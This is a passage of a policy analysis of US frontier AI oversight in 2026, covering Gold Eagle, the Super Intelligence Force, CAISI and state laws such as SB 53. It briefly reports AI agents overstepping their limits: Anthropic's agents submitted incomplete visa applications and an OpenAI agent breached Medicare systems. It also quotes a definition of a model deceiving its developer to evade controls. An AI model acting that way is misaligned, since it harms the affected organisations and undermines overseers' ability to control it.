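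SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a body that coordinates repairs to software flaws but does not order anyone to install them. At the launch, the administration had not specified who would run Gold Eagle daily, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programs. Because the government already supported public catalogues of software flaws, Gold Eagle needs to speed up repairs rather than just add another catalogue.

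Secrecy is a serious problem because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. Companies also worry that other parts of the government will see their data. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* reports that the Treasury had promised banks it would keep the results of its security scans private and away from regulators, a promise that fits awkwardly with a clearinghouse for sharing flaws across agencies. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial companies, warned against sharing flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share the flaws they find.

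### Who decides that a task is done?

In October 2024, a year after Biden signed his order, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due by then on time, more than 100 in all. It was judging its own work, and it counted a task as complete when an agency had issued the required document or taken the required step.

The Stanford researchers published a tracker that listed each of the 150 requirements with its deadline and the agency responsible, so that others could look for evidence of completion. Stanford had reason to be sceptical, because in 2022 its researchers had found public evidence of completion for fewer than 40% of the requirements in two earlier AI orders and a statute. The true figure may have been higher, since agencies do some work without publishing it. BIS's confidential survey of developers, for example, would have been hard to verify from outside.

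The GAO, which can ask agencies for internal records, reported in September 2024 that agencies had carried out all 13 of the requirements it checked on managing AI and recruiting AI staff. That supports the White House's claim, at least for a small sample. But these were mostly administrative steps, such as setting up a council or planning recruitment, and confirming that a council exists doesn't show that it improved any decisions.

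No comparable public tracker seems to exist for Order 14409. One would be easy to keep because the order sets so few tasks. It would be more useful if it included results, such as how long it took to repair a serious flaw, how many specialists were at work, and how many small hospitals had received tools they could use.

### Money and legal protection

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated. A president can order the Treasury to move staff to Gold Eagle or use funds that Congress has already made available for similar work, but he can't give Gold Eagle a new budget by order. The White House's launch statement therefore refers to "existing authorities and resources". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and says it is unclear how agencies will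 pay for the tools promised to states and local authorities.

Legal protection is harder to find than money. A company that reports a flaw may reveal a customer's secrets or admit that its product is unsafe. If it discusses the flaw with competitors, it may also worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that voluntarily share information about threats and flaws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the act protects these companies from lawsuits, exempts the sharing from antitrust law, keeps business information confidential and preempts conflicting state law.

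Only Congress can create these protections, as with a safe harbor for developers' reports. Officials could promise to keep a report secret, but that would not stop a customer from suing the company that sent it. In a July letter, several industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 act. They called the program "fundamentally at risk" without an extension of the act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

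Congress originally wrote the act to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed then and again early in 2026. On 3 February, Trump signed a retroactive extension that ran until 30 September 2026. A retroactive extension helps a company that risked sharing during the gap, but the company's lawyers could not have known that Congress would pass one. A temporary funding law then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, when the Defense Production Act is also due to lapse. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reports that the Senate passed the funding law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

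By early December, Congress had not renewed the act again. The House had approved an extension until 2035 in section 1706 of its annual defense bill, and 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep it. But the Senate had voted only 50 to 46 in July to begin debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the 2015 act, has also held up a long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech.

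Gold Eagle's legal protection now depended on another temporary funding law, which would run into late March. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran* reported that negotiators were optimistic and might attach the defense bill, but were still arguing over an unrelated issue, restrictions on military action against Iran.

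## How government, company and research teams organise the work

Many tasks in the frontier AI orders require several departments to work together. Gold Eagle, for example, involves the Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the White House. Biden and Trump named the responsible officials in their orders, but much of the work falls to people the orders don't mention, such as White House staff who follow up on deadlines and company lawyers who check what engineers have written.

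### Who writes an order

The clearance procedure that President Kennedy set in 1962 determines which offices check a draft executive order, but the White House seldom reveals who wrote the draft. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published by Hindustan Times in June, offers one of the few public clues about who was behind Order 14409. It described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had both pushed for security to play a bigger role when the government evaluates models.

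The final text fits that account. Bessent's department became one of the three leads for testing, and the leads must consult Cairncross. The Commerce Department, whose centre CAISI was already testing models, gained only a right to be consulted, which was added after the May draft. Such lists of officials give outsiders a rough idea of whose offices mattered in the drafting, but not of who won which argument.

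The last step was quick. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register (2026) scheduled it for publication on 5 June.

### Coordinating the agencies

Since 2023 the two presidents have tried four ways of getting agencies to work together on frontier AI.

| Arrangement | Who led it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council, under Order 14110 | Bruce Reed, deputy chief of staff | Coordinate the agencies and follow their progress |
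| Three presidential advisers, under Order 14179 | The advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security | Review what agencies had done under Order 14110; write the AI Action Plan |
| Shared lead, under section 3 of Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October 2026 | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence, with three vice chairs | Report to Trump on risks and recommend a response |

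Reed, who chaired Biden's council and worked close to the president, convened the departments on 29 January 2024, the day after the order's 90-day deadlines, to review their progress. They reported that they had completed every 90-day task, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces Key AI Actions Following October Executive Order* (2024). A fixed meeting like this puts pressure on a department that is running late, because it has to explain the delay to a senior White House official. But the departments were reporting on their own work.

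Some of the coordination happened at lower levels. A separate task force ran the hiring of AI specialists across the government, and the Department of Health and Human Services set up its own AI task force, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

Within departments, the chief AI officer often has another job. FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of the roughly two dozen officers on a White House-led council in 2025. Five were also their agency's chief information officer, five had senior data roles and three were chief technology officers. The reporters compiled their own list because the one published by the Biden administration was no longer public. These officials mainly deal with the government's own use of AI, and they have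 to fit work on a frontier-model order around their other duties.

In January 2025, Trump directed the three advisers in the table, in Order 14179, to review all actions taken under Biden's order with whichever agency heads they thought relevant (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, headed by Michael Kratsios, then led the writing of the AI Action Plan and took charge of overseeing it, according to the House Science Committee (2026). A small White House team can write a plan quickly, but it needs the agencies to carry it out.

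By contrast, Order 14409 divided the lead among three agencies. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, but Trump named nobody to settle other disagreements between the three. The Treasury and the White House's cyber office soon disagreed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was planning to leave. A White House spokesperson said that Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together.

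Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order had told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. The White House still declared the voluntary framework finished on 3 August, two days after the deadline, so the quarrel did not delay the work for long. It may have affected what the agencies agreed on, but outsiders cannot check that while the framework is unpublished.

### The Super Intelligence Force

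Trump announced the fourth arrangement, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. The task force coordinates the government's AI policy and its contacts with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ferguson was a state solicitor general, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They know markets, law and technology companies,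 but none has made a career of testing AI models, and all four have large organisations to run.

The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Two outsiders also take part: David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

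#### What it has to produce

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its report to Trump is due on 12 February 2027. The report must cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The charter also includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. The White House can extend the task force beyond 120 days or move its functions to an agency.

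The leaders have divided some of the work. Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on the White House accord, though Cairncross lost his post the following month. Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, which would require a statute, as with Gold Eagle.

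The task force has assigned part of the analysis to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which is to report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs the council, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Its first members included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to OnMSFT.

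These people know the industry well, but several of them have a lot of money at stake in the report's conclusions. Nvidia and Meta are also parties to the accord that the task force is meant to follow up, and Sacks warned in June that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. An assessment from outside the industry would make the report easier to trust.

#### What power it has

The task force has no known legal power over companies, but it has already given them instructions. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repetition, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The four leaders also warned all developers that "delayed notification"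 would "not be tolerated", but did not specify a deadline or a penalty.

Some members bring powers from their own agencies. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI survey by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), notes that the FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices and can study whole industries. Bullock and colleagues thought the agency was unlikely to use these powers to license models but might use them to keep track of developers. Ferguson's FTC might therefore be able to question developers even if the Defense Production Act lapsed. Michael's influence comes instead from the Pentagon's importance as a customer.

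It is unclear how far the task force wants to go. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites, and officials have said that industry will remain the main means of managing risk. But Clayton used the visa case to explain why the task force is considering mandatory reporting, and Kupor told CNBC that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes Kupor's version, in which outside auditors could report to a company's board while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law.

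Democrats doubt that any of this replaces legislation. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority Clayton would have, or whether he would review the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her point would hold even if the task force did excellent work, because a president can dissolve a task force as easily as create one.

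### CAISI between two masters

None of the task force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's main model tester. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described CAISI as the industry's primary contact in government and let it continue its work on evaluations and voluntary agreements, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. CAISI's position has since become much weaker.

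CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At more than $500,000 a day, OpenAI's search of its own logs would use up CAISI's annual funding in less than three weeks.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over, and some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

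In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Order 14409. Its testers kept working internally. By November, CAISI had still not resumed publication, although the voluntary framework had been complete for three months.

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing the news site The Information, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had prompted the move. By November, two former officials had described the arrangement to the Associated Press as an informal request that CAISI's officials report to a White House office.

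#### A loss of independence or a gain in standing?

Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a broader pattern of the administration treating model safety as a national security matter. In his view, this approach lends itself to secrecy and gives less attention to risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

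Others think that CAISI could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. They have a point. A test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and in June the Commerce Department apparently could not protect its own centre's right to publish. That month's national security memorandum mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. Officials would be less likely to overlook CAISI if its staff worked beside the president's science adviser.

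The evidence so far favours the critics. CAISI was never legally independent of the president, since it belongs to an executive department, and the White House had removed a director well before the new arrangement. But it used to publish, which allowed outsiders to notice if its conclusions changed for no technical reason. It no longer does, and no budget increase has been announced.

An informal reporting line is also a problem because no public document sets out who may change a finding or order a test. To show that the move has strengthened CAISI, the White House could appoint a permanent director, let the centre publish again and ask Congress for more money. OpenAI has already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

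CAISI's role also depends on what the companies' own auditors do. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testing is for if developers are setting up internal evaluation teams and hiring outside firms. One answer is that government testers don't rely on developers for business, whereas a developer can limit an outside firm's access or end its contract. Under a voluntary system, though, government testers still need the developer's permission.

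### Inside the companies

No developer appears to have published an account of how it answered BIS's survey in January 2024. The DPA's confidentiality rule restricts what officials may disclose, so it would not have stopped a company from describing its own process. We have to infer what the work involves from the survey's questions and a few documented cases.

Suppose BIS sends its questionnaire to Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, which has 30 days to answer. The engineers who run the training cluster count the operations and describe the planned run. The security team explains how it protects the weights. The evaluation team supplies the red-team results and explains how the testers obtained them. Policy staff, who know the officials, can ask them what an unclear question means.

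The company's lawyers read everything, because a deliberate omission could lead to prosecution and a frank answer could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. They may want a shorter answer than the evaluators do. Someone senior has to settle the disagreement before the deadline, preferably someone who doesn't need the model to launch on time.

Preparing a model for government testing takes a different mix of staff. Before any test begins, lawyers and security staff have to agree with officials on how the government will protect the model. Engineers then have to provide a working version, perhaps with its safeguards removed. The product team must leave time for the test before the launch, and policy staff discuss with officials which partners get early access. Because the benchmark is classified, the company may also need employees with security clearances to discuss the results in detail.

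Scale AI's work with CAISI on the DualChem benchmark is better documented. Their research agreement, announced in February 2025, let government and company staff work together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, worked alongside CAISI. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that the company had the capacity to build good tests, while the government knew the risks and could bring people together.

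Fenkell thinks the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which is a sensible division. But Scale sells testing infrastructure and hopes to repeat the project in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this arrangement. Its experience is also not a good guide to what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic, because Scale was building a test rather than submitting its own frontier model to one.

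Two crises in 2026 show a little more about how developers organise this work. Anthropic needed engineers and researchers as well as lawyers to respond to the export-control directive in June. At OpenAI, the security team documented the Medicare breach 29 days before the company emailed Services Australia. The public record does not show who had the authority to send the email sooner. A company should assign that authority before an incident.

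Companies may soon need permanent staff for this work. The June memorandum gave agencies until October to create a partnership between frontier developers and national security agencies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The partners are to share threat intelligence, red-team models together and help secure advanced systems. At a small developer, the same three or four people might have to do all of it.

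### Trackers, legal surveys and draft provisions

Outside groups do some of the work that officials have no time for or would rather avoid. The simplest of these tasks is keeping track of documents. AGORA stores plain-text copies of AI laws and orders, tags them by theme and records whether they are in force, so a researcher can search hundreds of texts in one place.

AGORA's entry for the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Order 14409, also shows why such archives need editors. A machine wrote the summary, and AGORA warns that no editor has reviewed it. The summary mentions the classified benchmark but leaves out the voluntary framework for developers, which is the part of the order that matters most to them. It also says the order enhances "AI capacity to protect against illegal computer access", when section 4 tells the Attorney General to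 give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Legal surveys show officials and their critics which powers a president already has. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues examined 15 such powers, starting with those they considered most useful. They concluded that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. But they thought the government was likely to make further use of export controls, and reasonably likely to use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) and conditions on federal funding. Within two years, the Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic's models, and Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA and demanded new terms in AI contracts.

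The survey also found that BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994, which helps explain why it wanted so much information in 2024. Bullock and colleagues could say little about the new survey because almost nothing about it was public. They relied partly on a Stanford assessment, which had concluded from news reports and the Commerce Department's statements that the reporting requirement had taken effect.

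Other groups write proposals that an official could adopt. Liu's plan for independent assessors, which the Federation of American Scientists published six days before the task force adopted its charter, borrows its structure from FedRAMP. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines a cloud service and federal agencies decide whether to authorise it. Liu names the agencies that would act and the research centres they could use, which would leave an official fewer details to work out. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen set out priorities for the task force that range from industry self-regulation to the security of open-weight models, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. No official text appears to have adopted either set of proposals so far.

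It is hard to prove that an outside proposal changed an executive order. Industry lobbying probably helped shorten the government's access to models under Order 14409, but the White House did not have to explain why it settled on 30 days. The AI Action Plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, so it is equally hard to trace a sentence in the plan to any one of them.

The influence of outside comments is easier to trace in rulemaking. In its January 2024 cloud proposal, the Commerce Department discussed the 2021 comments that led it to include an exemption for foreign subsidiaries. That change took more than two years, however, and the rule appears never to have taken effect.

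## What survives when an order is revoked, and how state and federal law fit in

Trump could dissolve the Super Intelligence Force with one signature, and a successor could cancel Order 14409 the same way. Biden's Order 14110 lasted 448 days, but some of the measures agencies and companies took because of it are still in place.

### What ended on 20 January 2025

When Trump revoked the order, the Commerce Department no longer had to collect reports from developers, and agencies could drop unfinished tasks. Little changed for developers that day, because BIS had surveyed them only once and had never completed its reporting rule.

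Revoking an order doesn't undo what agencies have already done under it. The guides NIST published in July 2024 still existed, and the budget office's memorandum M-24-10 still applied. In Order 14179, issued three days after the revocation, Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might conflict with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If they couldn't finish at once, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion on buying AI, M-24-18, and took slightly longer.

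Trump had to allow for proposals because an agency can withdraw a guide overnight, but it usually needs another round of notice and comment to repeal a final rule, and it must give good reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration because it had dropped, without adequate explanation, a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. If BIS had finalized its rule, companies might have had to keep filing quarterly notices for months after Biden's order was revoked, although BIS could have exempted them while it worked on the repeal.

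Congress could have removed the rule faster. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new Congress can overturn rules from the last months of the old one by simple majorities, if the president agrees. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. In January 2025 this power covered rules issued since August 2024. BIS didn't publish its proposal until September, so Congress could have overturned the final rule no matter how quickly BIS finished it. A president who wants to protect a rule from this procedure has to finish it before the last summer of his term.

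### What lasted, and why

CAISI is the most visible survivor of the revocation. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required NIST to launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities. The Commerce Department founded the centre for this kind of work, but the order itself had not created it, so revoking the order did not close it. The Trump administration kept the centre under a new name. Congress still has not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a future commerce secretary could abolish it.

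The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued, because the companies had made them with the centre and both sides still wanted them. The National Academies finished their study of AI and biological risks after the revocation. Agencies still list their uses of AI every year because Congress had required it by statute. NIST's guides remained available, although Trump's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that one of the guides builds on.

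The threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted Biden's order, even though it was supposed to apply only until the Commerce Department chose a better one. California copied it into a statute in nearly the same words, New York adopted it too, and two members of Congress used it in a federal bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill, like California's law, would count both the original training run and any later substantial modification toward the threshold.

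An order's effects survive its revocation if they have already been written into a final rule, a statute or a contract, or have become established practice. Only Congress can repeal a statute, and it normally needs the president's signature. An agency needs months to repeal a final rule, and a company can challenge the repeal in court. A contract lasts until it expires or one side ends it, and a practice lasts as long as people find it useful. Biden's reporting requirement had taken none of these forms within the federal government, so it disappeared completely when the order was revoked.

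If a successor revoked Trump's Order 14409, CISA's directive on software flaws would remain in force until CISA withdrew it, because the directive rests on a statute. FedRAMP has already written matching rules for cloud companies. The voluntary testing framework would be much less secure, since the White House has never published it and no statute requires anyone to use it. Developers might still submit their models to CAISI, but under agreements that predate the order.

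### Trump's order against state AI laws

With no federal reporting duty in force, states wrote their own. Trump responded on 11 December 2025 with Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He did not declare any state law void. Instead he gave officials several ways to put pressure on states:

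- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **A list.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- **Money.** States on the list lose access to some federal broadband funds, as far as federal law allows. Agencies also had to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.
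- **Federal agencies.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when its law against deceptive practices displaces state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, received the task on reporting.
- **Congress.** Two presidential advisers had to draft legislation to displace conflicting state laws. They could not propose displacing lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, but Trump made no such exception for reports on frontier models.

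Section 6 requires the FCC's chairman only to open a proceeding on whether the commission should set nationwide reporting rules for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. The commission could therefore hold the proceeding and decide against setting any rules. The chairman has 90 days to open it, starting only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. If the department had published on its deadline, 11 March 2026, the chairman would have had until 9 June.

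No federal standard had emerged by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement, none of which came from the FCC.

The FCC asked about state AI laws in September 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, but as part of a different inquiry. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) explains that the inquiry concerned state and local rules that slow the building of telecommunications networks. The commission asked whether it should eventually examine AI laws in the same way.

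### Can an order or the FCC displace state law?

Under the Constitution, state law gives way to valid federal law, including rules that agencies make under powers granted by Congress. An executive order can override state law only if it also draws on a power granted by Congress, and no statute gives the president general authority over state AI laws. Days after Trump signed his order, Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order indirectly supports Butler's point, since it sends the problem to courts, agencies and Congress.

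The FCC's power is also doubtful. In 1986 the Supreme Court told the FCC that an agency can't displace state law unless Congress has given it power to act. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, made a similar argument in the earlier inquiry. They wrote that the FCC can overrule local policies that effectively block telecommunications networks, but that stretching this power to decisions made by software would let it regulate "the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law". They also considered the FCC's questions too vague to lead to a lawful rule, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC To Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws* (2026).

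The industry groups that supported the FCC asked for much less than section 6 would need. INCOMPAS, a trade association, wanted the commission to look at state limits on using AI to manage networks, prevent fraud and process permits. It called this "targeted" because the FCC would not be regulating AI models in general. A reporting standard for frontier models would be that kind of general regulation. The commission would have to explain how a law about wires and radio covers training a model in a developer's own data centre, and it probably could not.

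The task force's constitutional arguments are more serious. A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a California rule about training has effects across the country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork, even though most affected farms were out of state. It rejected a general ban on state laws with effects in other states. A reporting law that treats Californian and outside developers alike should have a good chance of surviving under that decision.

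The First Amendment may be the bigger risk for states. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to speak on controversial subjects. States can more easily defend a requirement to report facts, such as that an AI agent entered a hospital's network, than a requirement to publish an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

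#### Pressure without a ruling

The FTC proposed its policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to displace state law. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant quoted in Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, thought the real effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". He also said the federal government risks its own First Amendment problem if it decides which outputs count as neutral.

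Federal pressure may have been enough to get Colorado to weaken its AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department backed the challenge. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure can't fully explain the change, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

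A bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called the bill unfixable. Fiefia withdrew it but plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

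### What the states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain the kind of mandatory reporting that the federal government abandoned. Illinois has its own frontier law, SB 315. All three appear to have influenced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the law firm DLA Piper on the draft's resemblance to these laws. The draft's incident deadlines, as reported in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), match California's.

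| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework | Safety framework; risks and test results before each release |
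| What they report to government | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
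| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |

California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. On that basis, OpenAI, which had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, would have had until 27 August to report it, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI probably didn't have to tell California at all, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers four things:

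- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Medicare case, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth item might apply, and OpenAI could argue that its agent had not deceived anyone. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 define a control incident much more broadly, but have no deadline or penalty. Neither system would have required the report that Services Australia needed.

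SB 53 also requires the developer to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the victim. It offers one sensible way to combine state and federal rules. The office can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then comply by following the federal version, without a court or Congress having to displace the state law. A federal agency could use this provision by publishing a standard with a firm reporting deadline.

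### One rulebook, or a floor?

Technology companies want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that displacing such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

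The small-business argument against frontier reporting laws is weak because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a company can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The states' different definitions and forms would still take extra time to handle, but a common form would save most of it.

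Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but still let them regulate how people use the models. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months. The audits and the draft's transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its current funding. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI nonetheless said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

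The package was then split into separate bills. Those assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules for frontier developers went into the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would have kept their rules for people who deploy or use AI, their protections for children and their control over what they buy.

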